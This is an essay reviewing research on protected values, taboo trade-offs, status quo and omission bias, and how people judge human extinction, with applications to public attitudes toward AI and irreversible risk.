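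Participants judged the administrator more kindly when he had to choose between the lives of two boys. In this case they also preferred him to decide slowly, whichever boy he chose. A child dies whether the administrator picks the money or the other boy, and the death is equally permanent, so neither permanence nor severity explains why participants found one choice outrageous and the other forgivable. The scenarios do not test whether permanence also matters, because none involved a temporary harm.

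People can also come to see a taboo trade-off as a tragic one. Iliev and colleagues describe a study in which Tetlock questioned people who firmly opposed any market in human organs. He told them that sales would be legal only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that the poor would get help paying for transplants, and that need would not drive the poor to sell their organs. After hearing this, 40% changed their minds.

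The trade's apparent purpose and fairness had changed, but nobody had offered them a higher price for giving up their principle. The same could happen with AI. Risking human survival for a company's profit would be a taboo trade-off, but risking it to cure cancer would mean weighing lives against other lives. Some people who reject the first outright might be willing to discuss the second.

### How firmly people hold to their refusals

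Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to test whether people would relax their stated refusals. Their simplest method was to ask for counterexamples. The Philadelphia students could imagine a sufficient benefit for 53% of the actions they had ruled out, but they withdrew only about 10% of their refusals. The effect was larger in an experiment with 63 people online. When participants had to write down a benefit that might justify an action, refusals fell from 48% to 34%. Refusals of actions the researchers had not challenged hardly changed (46% before and 47% after), so people evidently don't look for exceptions unless asked.

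Conflicts between two protected values were less of a problem than one might expect. The participants who imagined being president also had to choose between pairs of programmes they wanted to protect. In 66% of these cases, on average, they did not think it would be immoral to cut either one. But in 23% of cases they said such choices could always be avoided, about twice the rate for programmes they did not protect (12%).

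The most revealing experiments varied the probability of harm. If no benefit could compensate for losing a species, none should compensate for a 10% chance of losing one, because a government that took that chance 100 times would lose about ten species. Baron and Leshner had 49 people play a regulator deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several wild plants and the animals that eat them. For each harm, participants rated how willing they were to approve the wheat at various odds, then said whether they could accept the harm at all. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

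| Chance of harm | Approval where participants had no protected value | Approval where participants had a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

The right-hand column covers cases in which participants said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or not even then. Yet in 43% of those cases they approved it when the chance of harm was one in ten million. People expressed a protected value in 18% of cases when the wheat might wipe out one wild plant species, 33% when it might wipe out several, and 29% when it might kill one in every million people who ate it. The risk of a few human deaths therefore provoked more absolute refusals than the risk of permanently losing one plant species.

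Participants may have treated a chance of one in ten million as zero, which would leave their principle intact. Baron and Leshner, who describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", therefore varied the amount of harm as well as its probability in a final experiment with 52 people. The ten harms included the extinction of an animal species, the loss of an unrecorded language and the "irreversible decay" of a museum painting. People with protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million risk of a single instance of harm more than half the time. They became less accepting as the number of instances rose from 1 to 125, and this effect was no weaker for protected values than for others.

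That phrase fits the low end of the scale better than the high end. At a one-in-ten chance of harm, people with protected values rejected the wheat more than nine times out of ten, even with a guaranteed benefit. The implications for a dangerous technology depend on how likely people think disaster is. Two people could both call extinction unacceptable whatever the benefit and still disagree about a project because one estimates the risk at one in ten and the other at one in ten million.

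### Protected values in three countries

Most of these participants were American students. In a rare cross-country comparison from 1996, Lim and Baron studied 58 students in Malaysia, 90 in Singapore and 66 in the United States. Students rejected an action absolutely in 54.5% of responses. Students in the three countries protected different things, but their overall rates of absolute rejection did not differ significantly.

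| Action | Malaysia | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying natural forests and so causing extinctions | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| Logging untouched old-growth forests | 67% | 51% | 57% |
| Fishing with explosives that damage coral reefs | 78% | 71% | 51% |
| Exporting toxic waste to poorer countries | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Admitting a student to university because of race | 68% | 81% | 62% |
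| Banning art that some people find offensive | 28% | 9% | 37% |

About two-thirds of students in each country said that nothing could justify destroying forests if it caused extinctions, which gives some hope that people in different cultures might agree to rule out permanent losses. But the students were at least as firm about some matters that have little to do with permanence. More Singaporean students ruled out race-based admissions than extinctions, though a university can change its admissions policy the following year.

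Lim and Baron had expected the countries to differ by broad category, such as rights or the environment, but nearly all the differences instead matched local traditions or government policy. Singapore's government had banned art it considered disruptive and prided itself on rewarding merit. The American and Malaysian governments both had policies that favoured some racial groups. If politics shapes which values people protect, a government that promotes a technology for long enough might affect what its citizens consider unthinkable.

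The students also differed on whether people must try to stop an action that violates a protected value. Among those who ruled out an action absolutely, 89% of Malaysians and 86% of Singaporeans said that people had an obligation to try to stop it, compared with 76% of Americans. This difference could matter more for a treaty than differences over whether an act is wrong, because a treaty would need its supporters to believe that others must comply too.

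The sample limits how well these findings generalize, since all the students answered in English and those in Asia attended prestigious universities. Lim and Baron also chose the 20 actions from a list of 53 after a pilot study with American and Malaysian students, so the overall rate of 54.5% is a poor measure of how much of everyday morality is absolute.

### Sacred land and a sacred nuclear programme

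Outside the laboratory, refusing a trade can have serious consequences. Ginges, Atran and colleagues studied attitudes to possible peace deals between Israelis and Palestinians in 2007. The science journalist Begley recounts in *when nukes become sacred* that adding money to a deal over Jerusalem increased the number of Palestinians who said they would resort to violence to keep their claim to the city. They apparently took the money as an insult, since it should have softened their opposition if they had only been holding out for better terms. Participants in Tetlock's experiments were similarly outraged by the administrator who put a price on a boy's life. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review, extends the point to programmes that try to buy off or punish committed extremists, warning that these "could well backfire".

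Jerusalem has been holy for many centuries, but a value can become sacred much faster than that. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, asked Iranians whether their country should give up its nuclear programme. There were 72 participants, all college graduates, with an average age of 28. The blog Irtiqa (2010) quotes the results:

| View of giving up the programme | Share of participants |
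|---|---|
| It definitely needs to happen | 22% |
| No objection | 15% |
| Acceptable if the benefits are great enough | 52% |
| Unacceptable, however great the benefits | 11% |

Some Iranians thus treated the programme as sacred, which led them to disapprove more strongly of deals that offered money to end it. In this sample, 11% is only about eight people, so the finding shows that some people hold this view but not how common it is. Most participants would have considered a trade.

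Some Iranians held nuclear technology sacred as part of their sovereignty and considered giving it up forbidden. If citizens of a country came to see its AI programme the same way, they might reject any international limit on it as absolutely as others reject the risk of extinction. Sacred values often conflict in this way. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* gives the example of abortion, where some people hold a woman's right to choose sacred and others a fetus's right to life.

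### Absolute opposition to uses of AI

Some people already reject certain uses of AI on principle. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, De Mello and colleagues found that most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. An earlier version of the paper reports that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the risks and benefits.

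In a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), one of the researchers reports that they analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was moralised even more than vaccines and genetically modified food. An increase of one standard deviation in a person's moralisation score predicted a 42% drop in their use of AI, even when using it would have benefited them. Some of the scores dated from 573 days earlier.

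According to the summary, opponents' practical arguments are rationalisations of a feeling. But some opponents may have doubted that AI could ever prove safe, and so not taken the hypothetical seriously. An opponent who says that no evidence would change their mind is like Baron and Leshner's students at the start of the interview, before anyone had asked them for a counterexample.

Friis and Riley asked 2,357 American adults in 2025 which jobs AI should be allowed to take over. Participants rated a sample from 940 occupations twice, once for AI as it was and once for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations when people imagined the better AI. Resistance did not change for a small group of occupations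 that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Replacing these workers is not obviously irreversible, since a nursery that regretted using AI could hire people again. The researchers' scale for this kind of repugnance measures concerns about human dignity and betrayal.

The most complete ranking of AI uses comes from *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), in which 589 Americans rated 100 uses and treatments of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons came last, at 1.31. Aversion to irreversible harm may explain that score, but a company deliberately feeding an AI false training data scored almost as low (1.50), even though it could train a new system on accurate data. Respondents were fairly comfortable with an organisation shutting down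 an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing (5.24), though many of them may not have believed the claim.

Eriksson and colleagues could predict 91.4% of the variation in acceptability from how risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural a use seemed and whether it reduced accountability. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%. Permanence was not one of the five qualities, so we can't tell from these ratings whether it would have improved the prediction. The researchers also did not ask whether a great enough benefit could make a use acceptable, so even a score of 1.31 does not establish a protected value.

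The broadest international evidence concerns weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants judged six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country.

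Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it also fell as humans lost control. Deaths are just as irreversible in an air strike on a target identified by AI as in an attack by a fully autonomous weapon, but people found the autonomous weapon less acceptable. Jungherr and colleagues also measured agreement with principles such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who held these principles were more opposed to fully autonomous lethal force, but not to military AI in general. People who saw greater risks from AI, including a threat to humanity's existence, were if anything more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as a strategic necessity.

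People oppose AI for different reasons. *God or the machine* (2026) reports that people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI, both in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and among 411 religious Americans. One possible reason is an aversion to playing God, which a secular critic of autonomous weapons would not share. A believer who objects to artificial minds in general would also want different rules from a critic who objects only to autonomous weapons.

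A registered trial, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, could show how absolute such objections are. Participants consider replacing an existing system with an alternative that is 1% better, then 5%, and so on up to 100%. The researchers ask separately about performance, equal treatment and cost, and classify people who refuse every offer as "never-switchers". They could test whether permanence matters by telling half the participants that the old system would remain available for a year and the other half that it would be gone for good.

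## Status quo bias and omission bias as rival explanations

A person who refuses to replace an existing system with one that is twice as good may be averse to losing the old one permanently. They may instead prefer what is already in place (status quo bias) or be reluctant to be the one who changes it (omission bias). Either bias could explain much of what looks like a dislike of permanent harm.

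### A preference for what is already there

The classic evidence for status quo bias comes from choices in which nothing permanent was at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the student has inherited a large sum of money from a great-uncle and can invest it in

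- a moderate-risk company, whose shares have a 50% chance of rising by 30% within a year and a 30% chance of falling by 20%;
- a high-risk company, whose shares have a 40% chance of doubling and a 30% chance of falling by 40%;
- treasury bills, which will almost certainly return 9%;
- municipal bonds, which return 6% free of tax.

Other students read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four investments, and that the taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant. When the money came as cash, 32% of students chose the municipal bonds. When it was already in those bonds, 47% kept them, and when it was in another investment, only 21% switched to the bonds. The groups were small (47% is 9 students out of 19), but 17 of the 24 options in the four-option questions followed the same pattern.

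Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to all their questions to estimate the size of the bias. If *N* is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is yet in place, then

$$\text{share when it is the status quo} = 0.17 + 0.83N$$

$$\text{share when something else is the status quo} = 0.83N$$

With four equally popular options, *N* is 0.25. The option already in place gets about 38% of the choices, and each of the others gets about 21%. The advantage is largest for unpopular options and disappears for an option that everyone would have chosen anyway.

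Students could sell the bonds and buy them back the next day, so irreversibility aversion cannot explain why some kept them. The same is true of a question about renting offices. Students who imagined running a consulting firm in an older building valued a move to a newer one at 10.1% of the newer building's rent, on average. Students whose firm was already in the newer building wanted a rent reduction of 22.4% to leave it, even though the new landlord would pay for the move. People can evidently be very reluctant to make a change they could easily reverse.

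Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios with two groups of Americans recruited online (311 and 316 people). They registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The bias reappeared when participants chose investments, job offers from colleges, and how a highway safety commission should divide its budget, but mostly did not when they chose the colour of a new car.

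Xiao and colleagues suggest that people imagined drawbacks to switching that the scenarios did not mention. Changing the colour of a car on order takes one call to the dealer, and the buyer knows what they will get, whereas leaving a job at one college for another means moving house, making new friends and perhaps regretting it. The replication did not vary these drawbacks, so it could not test this explanation.

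If the explanation is right, some of what researchers call status quo bias may be a reluctance to do things that are hard to undo, since a loss counts as irreversible if undoing it would be prohibitively expensive. But the bias was strongest for the highway budget, where the odds of choosing a particular split were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current split as when another was. A commission can ordinarily revise its budget the following year, so permanence is unlikely to be the main reason for the bias in that case.

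### Separating the present state from doing nothing

In the scenarios about portfolios, offices and budgets, subjects could keep the status quo by doing nothing. Choosing it could therefore reflect a preference for the present state or a reluctance to act. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated the two with scenarios in which change would happen unless someone prevented it. Subjects preferred inaction even when it brought change. They also reacted more strongly to a bad outcome if someone's action had caused it, whether or not that action had preserved the status quo.

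Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, later described the full set of comparisons alongside a study by Schweitzer.

| Options | What people preferred |
|---|---|
| Do nothing and keep the status quo, or act and change it | The status quo |
| Act and keep the status quo, or do nothing and let it change | Letting it change |
| Act to keep the status quo, or act to change it | No preference in Ritov and Baron's study, the status quo in Schweitzer's |
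| Do nothing and get one new outcome, or act and get another | Doing nothing |

The second row is the most informative, because a person who simply preferred the status quo would have acted to keep it. Much of what earlier researchers attributed to status quo bias thus appears to be omission bias. But Baron and Ritov's own 1994 experiments also found some preference for the status quo that omission bias did not explain, which agrees with Schweitzer's result.

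People may prefer inaction partly because they expect to regret their actions more. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students in Israel to compare two investors who had each earned 6,000 shekels and would have earned 10,000 with the other company's shares. One had kept their old shares, while the other had switched. Of the students, 68% thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better. The same share said so when both investors had lost money. But when each investor had ended up with the better of the two results, more students thought the one who had switched would feel better. People seem to treat inaction as normal and to feel more strongly about the results of departing from it.

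Omission bias can occur even when the harm is not permanent. Baron and Ritov recount an earlier experiment about John, a tennis player who can beat Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill, and who knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version, John recommends a salad dressing that contains the pepper. In the other, he is about to recommend it when Lendl orders it himself, and John says nothing. Lendl would presumably recover in both versions. Ten of 33 subjects thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought his silence was worse.

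The bias can also lead people to accept a greater risk of permanent harm. In another experiment that Baron and Ritov describe, subjects imagined that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. They named the highest death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who wanted only to avoid a child's death would accept any rate below 10. Most subjects set a limit well below 9, and those who were reluctant set it at about 5 on average. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, leaving their child with a risk of death 4 in 10,000 higher than if vaccinated.

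Subjects showed much less omission bias when told that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Many were apparently troubled by the thought of causing the death of a child who would otherwise have lived. The dam problem, which Ritov and Baron used to link omission bias to protected values, also involves permanent losses whichever option is chosen. In both dilemmas, many people gave more weight to how a loss came about than to the number of permanent losses.

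### The reversal test

Philosophers have proposed a way to check for status quo bias without running an experiment. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define the bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, which leaves room for good reasons to stay put. Their main example is a safe and affordable genetic technology that would make people more intelligent. Some critics expect the consequences to be bad overall, perhaps because people would become more competitive or invent worse weapons. The test has four steps:

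1. Identify the quantity that the proposal would change, in this case average intelligence.
2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good.
3. If the critic thinks that either change would make things worse, ask why the present level should happen to be better than those on either side of it.
4. If the critic has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity such as intelligence can take many values, and only a few of them can be better than the values immediately above and below. It would be a coincidence if humanity were already at one of those. Their reversal test therefore shifts the burden of proof to defenders of the present level, who may be able to meet it. Bostrom and Ord do not regard the argument as proof of bias.

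A defender of the status quo may say that a change would cost more than it was worth. Bostrom and Ord accept that converting the United States to the metric system might be so expensive that keeping the old units is reasonable, even though few people doubt that metric is better. They say much the same about making everyone four inches taller, because people would need new clothes and buildings and would gain little. But they argue that if intelligence were raised, society would bear the costs of the change once and keep the benefits permanently. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, for example, but they often do that for trivial reasons.

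Another possible defence of the status quo is that the consequences of change are too uncertain. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits. Early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. Uncertainty therefore favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They add that a more intelligent population might be better at preventing other disasters, such as pandemics, so refusing the technology would also carry risks.

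This reply is weaker when a change is irreversible and people can learn more by waiting. Suppose that raising some quantity is equally likely to turn out to be worth 12 or −10, and that lowering it offers the same odds. Each change is worth 1 on average, so both are better than no change by Bostrom and Ord's standard. But if a trial will soon reveal how each would turn out, someone can wait and make a change only if the result is good. Waiting for the result of just one is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6. That person would oppose both changes today because of the option value of keeping both possible, even without believing that the present level is best.

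Bostrom and Ord also devised a Double Reversal Test, which takes costs and risks into account. In their scenario, a poison that cannot be removed has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. They expect that people would want to use a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later the poison begins to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to stop that. A person who would let the rise happen has accepted a more intelligent population and the costs and risks of the transition, and so has little reason to oppose the therapy in a world without the poison.

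The example is a thought experiment, so it provides no data on how many people would agree. Still, Bostrom and Ord made the therapy permanent and did not expect this to put anyone off.

In conservation, the reversal test can show that a person's preference is not due to status quo bias. Someone who opposes the loss of a species from a river, but would be happy to see another species return to it, prefers more species to fewer and is not simply attached to the present number. The test works less well for all-or-nothing outcomes, since Bostrom and Ord designed it for quantities that can change gradually, and they concede that its results are less definite for very large changes. It also covers only consequences, so it does not fully address the objection that people have no right to destroy a species, whatever the results. Other philosophers have since argued that the test is useful in fewer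 situations than Bostrom and Ord supposed.

### When doing nothing causes the permanent loss

As Bostrom and Ord point out, "the status quo" can mean the current state of the world or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. These differ for a species in decline, which exists now but will die out if people do nothing. A person who wants to save the species might therefore be showing status quo bias in the first sense, and a person who wants to leave it alone might be showing it in the second. A good test of irreversibility aversion should avoid this ambiguity by using two options that both change the current state.

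Suppose a flood is coming down a river towards two marshes. The flood will ruin the east marsh if the gatekeeper does nothing, and the west marsh if the gatekeeper opens a gate. The valley changes either way, so a preference for its current state favours neither option. One marsh will recover and the other never will, but the one that will recover is larger by enough that people consider the two losses equally big apart from their permanence.

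Suppose each loss has a badness of 10, omission bias adds 3 to a loss that the gatekeeper causes by acting, and irreversibility aversion adds 5 to a permanent loss. In each pair in the table, the first number is the badness of doing nothing and the second is the badness of opening the gate.

| What influences the person | Only the east marsh is gone for good | Only the west marsh is gone for good |
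|---|---|---|
| Omission bias alone | 10 and 13: do nothing | 10 and 13: do nothing |
| Irreversibility aversion alone | 15 and 10: open the gate | 10 and 15: do nothing |
| Both | 15 and 13: open the gate | 10 and 18: do nothing |

In the right-hand column, acting causes the permanent loss, and all three kinds of people do nothing. Many arguments about new technologies have this form, because introducing the technology might do permanent damage and the cautious course is to refrain. Opposition to the technology then fits every explanation equally well. The explanations predict different choices in the left-hand column, where doing nothing causes the permanent loss.

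A researcher who looked at only one choice could still miss a weak aversion. If permanence added only 2, a person with both tendencies would compare 12 with 13 and do nothing, just like someone who did not mind permanence. The researcher would therefore need to compare how many people open the gate in this version and in one where both marshes recover. Omission bias should be the same in both versions, so it could not explain a difference.

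The experiments on vaccines and dams do not make this comparison because both options cause permanent losses, and neither do the investment scenarios, where nothing is permanent. Together, these studies do suggest that status quo bias and omission bias would be strong rivals to irreversibility aversion. If the average reluctant parent tolerates only half as much risk from a vaccine as from the disease, a modest dislike of permanent losses might not be enough to make people act.

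### How far the biases travel

Loss aversion, which may underlie part of both biases, is a central idea in prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They based it on the answers of students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States to questions about gambles. Researchers later asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 original questions, and published the results in 2020. The original pattern reappeared in 94% of the questions, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky's theory rests on contrasts between pairs of questions, and 12 of 13 contrasts replicated overall. Within individual countries, the share that replicated ranged from 77% in Chile and Bulgaria to 100% in Australia, mainland China and Hong Kong.

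The least reliable finding was the reflection effect, people's tendency to avoid risks when they stand to gain but take them when they stand to lose. It appeared in 73% of the tests across countries. The effect could matter for irreversible harm because a person facing a certain loss might risk an even worse one to escape it. Fourteen of the 19 countries were European, none was in Africa or South Asia, and two-thirds of the participants had been to university. The questions were also about money and did not give people an existing arrangement to keep, so they are only indirect evidence about status quo bias.

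*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest of these replications for moral judgments, with answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable it was to kill one person to save several. Only some versions required the killer to use their own physical force, as when pushing someone off a footbridge.

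Physical force made the killing less acceptable in all three groups of countries. In the trolley dilemma, it lowered acceptability ratings by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones. In the West, force mattered more when the killer intended the death as a means of saving the others, but the evidence for this was inconclusive in the East and mixed in the South. Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of participants from the main analysis, largely because more than half already knew such dilemmas. The effect of force remained when they included everyone.

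These results concern how a person kills, which is not quite the same as omission bias, because someone acts in every version and none compares killing with letting die. They do show that people in many countries care how a death comes about, even when the number of deaths and their permanence stay the same.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured the preference for inaction directly. Visitors to a website made 39.6 million decisions about whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Because the site varied who would die in each case, Awad and colleagues could estimate the preference for staying on course separately from other preferences, such as the preference for saving children. The preference for inaction was weaker than the three strongest preferences, which were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer,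 and the young over the old.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their answers. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster was mostly Latin America and places with French influence. Only two of the nine preferences, for saving pedestrians over passengers and people who obey the law over those who don't, appeared equally strong in all three clusters, and the preference for inaction was not one of them. House of Ethics' *The Cultural Basis of Ethical Choices*, a summary of the study, describes a preference for inaction as characteristic of the Western cluster.

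The visitors chose to take part, so they may not be typical of their countries. Each had to click on one of two outcomes, so nobody could avoid responsibility by doing nothing, as a parent can by refusing a vaccine. They were also judging a machine, and someone who dislikes taking action themselves may not mind a car that swerves.

None of these three projects compared permanent harm with reversible harm. The gambles involved only money, and the dilemmas mostly involved choosing between deaths. Their success in many countries is therefore not evidence for or against the universality of irreversibility aversion. Replication also could not settle whether a widespread bias would justify a norm, which is a moral question.

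If Chileans and Chinese both reject a technology that might do permanent damage, a shared dislike of losses could explain their agreement, even if they have no common view of permanence. Their agreement would be better evidence of irreversibility aversion if they also supported costly action to stop a permanent loss already under way, because omission bias would discourage them from acting.

Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. If people in one country are more reluctant to act, fewer of them may support a rescue even though they mind the permanent loss as much as people elsewhere do. Researchers could control for this by asking people in every country about the version of the flood in which both marshes recover, then measuring how much their answers change when one marsh never recovers.

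## Judgments of human extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case of a loss from which nothing recovers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and he predicted that most people would disagree.

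His view depends on the possibility that the surviving 1% would have children and rebuild, and that their descendants would go on living for a very long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives, or more than a million for every person alive today. If those lives count, losing them is far worse than any number of deaths among people alive today. If only the people killed in the war count, the first war does 99% as much harm as the second.

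The comparison seems like a natural test of aversion to irreversible harm, because humanity could recover from one war but not the other. People who have a strong aversion to such harm should agree with Parfit.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the question to members of the public in Britain and the United States, as part of a project with about 2,500 participants. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and did not say what the catastrophe was. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more believable.

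Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the death of everyone last then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%. Each participant saw one of five versions:

- **Plain:** a catastrophe immediately kills 80% or 100% of the world's population.
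- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- **Reminder:** the plain version, with a request to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% but would have no future if everyone died.
- **Utopia:** humanity, if it survives, goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

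The table shows how many participants found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues also gave two of the versions to Oxford students and to people who named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a drastic loss of humanity's potential) as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
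|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was correct. When the question came without any prompting, only about a fifth of the public agreed with him.

But the question sets a high bar. Suppose a participant gives the death of everyone alive a badness of 1, counts smaller death tolls in proportion, and adds *L* for the loss of humanity's future. The second difference is then greater only if

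$$(1 + L) - 0.8 > 0.8, \quad \text{that is, if } L > 0.6$$

Someone who thought losing the future was as bad as four billion extra deaths would have an *L* of about 0.5, and would still have said the first difference was greater. In Parfit's own version, *L* would have to exceed 0.98 for the second difference to be greater. The low figures therefore show that few people consider the lost future worse than the deaths of most people alive, though the rest may still care about it.

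The percentages also leave out participants who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including anyone who preferred human extinction to the survival of a fifth of humanity. Among those who saw the plain version, this excluded 17% of the British group and 34% of the Oxford students.

### Lost lives and a lost future

Schubert and colleagues suspected that people were thinking about the victims. Four-fifths of the deaths have already happened in the middle outcome, so the last fifth adds relatively little for someone picturing the dead. They tested this with zebras, because people would feel less for the individual victims and the loss of zebras would hardly affect humans. As expected, more people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras than when they were humans. Extinction is the standard example of an irreversible loss, but the example is apparently more effective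 when the species is not our own.

In the sterilisation version, nobody was killed. This doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad in Britain, but in the United States the increase was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .059). Childlessness is itself a harm to the living, and four-fifths of that harm already occurs in the middle outcome. But if everyone were sterile, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them, which might lead people to choose the second difference without considering future generations.

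The reminder came closest to testing permanence itself, because it specified which catastrophe humanity could recover from and which it could not, without describing how good the future would be. With the reminder, the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled in both countries. The plain version had not mentioned recovery, so some participants may have assumed that civilisation was finished either way and compared two permanent disasters. The reminder also directed participants' attention, and some may simply have given the answer it seemed to suggest. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans thought that the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference.

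Only the utopian version produced a clear majority for Parfit's view among the public. An aversion to irreversibility does not easily explain the results, because extinction is equally permanent in the reminder and utopian versions. The main difference between them was severity, meaning how much extinction would destroy. The comparison is imperfect because humanity *would* recover from the smaller catastrophe in the utopian version but only *could* recover in the reminder version. Testing a version that guaranteed recovery to a world no better than today's would show how much of the increase came from guaranteed recovery and how much from promised happiness.

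People also seem to care about what the future would contain. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that the better people expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction (*r* = .51). On average, they expected a future about as good as the present. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Australians are pessimistic about longterm future*, describes a poll with gloomier results. More Australians thought life would be worse for humanity than better in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years' time. For 10,000 years, 35% said worse, 20% said better and 45% were unsure. Participants given the utopian version therefore had to assume something that few people believe.

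The American participants were also lukewarm about the premise that the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, with an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Much of the philosophical case for Parfit's view relies on this premise. If an extra happy life adds nothing to the world, then 10<sup>16</sup> of them add nothing either, and the case against extinction has to rely on other reasons.

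One possible explanation is that people want humanity to continue for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola, Goodwin and Lewis found that people preferred a humanity that lasts longer with fewer people alive at once, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to one that ends sooner with more. They take this as support for a preference that goes beyond the welfare of future people. If they are right, people see humanity as irreplaceable, much like Sunstein's tiger. But some participants may just have liked the idea of a less crowded world.

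### Intuitions that move easily

People devoted to reducing existential risk answered very differently from the public. In the plain version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think this judgment may have helped draw these participants to the cause. But the researchers recruited them through the newsletter and social media groups of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Parfit's argument is well known in that movement, so some participants may have acquired the judgment from it.

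The specialists who argue most strongly for preventing extinction cannot assume that the public shares their reason. Most people in these studies would support preventing a catastrophe that killed everyone, but mainly because of the deaths, and they would be nearly as alarmed by one that killed 80%. That could be enough for an overlapping consensus on preventing extinction, but it would be a weaker basis for a rule that treated recoverable catastrophes as less important than irreversible ones.

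People might come closer to Parfit's view if they thought about extinction for longer. In both countries, participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is only a correlation, and reflective people may differ from others in many ways. Schubert, in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, concludes more cautiously that the public's views on extinction may be relatively unstable. He notes that small changes in wording often shift answers in psychology studies, and suggests that the effect may be especially large here because the questions are hard and most people have never thought much about them.

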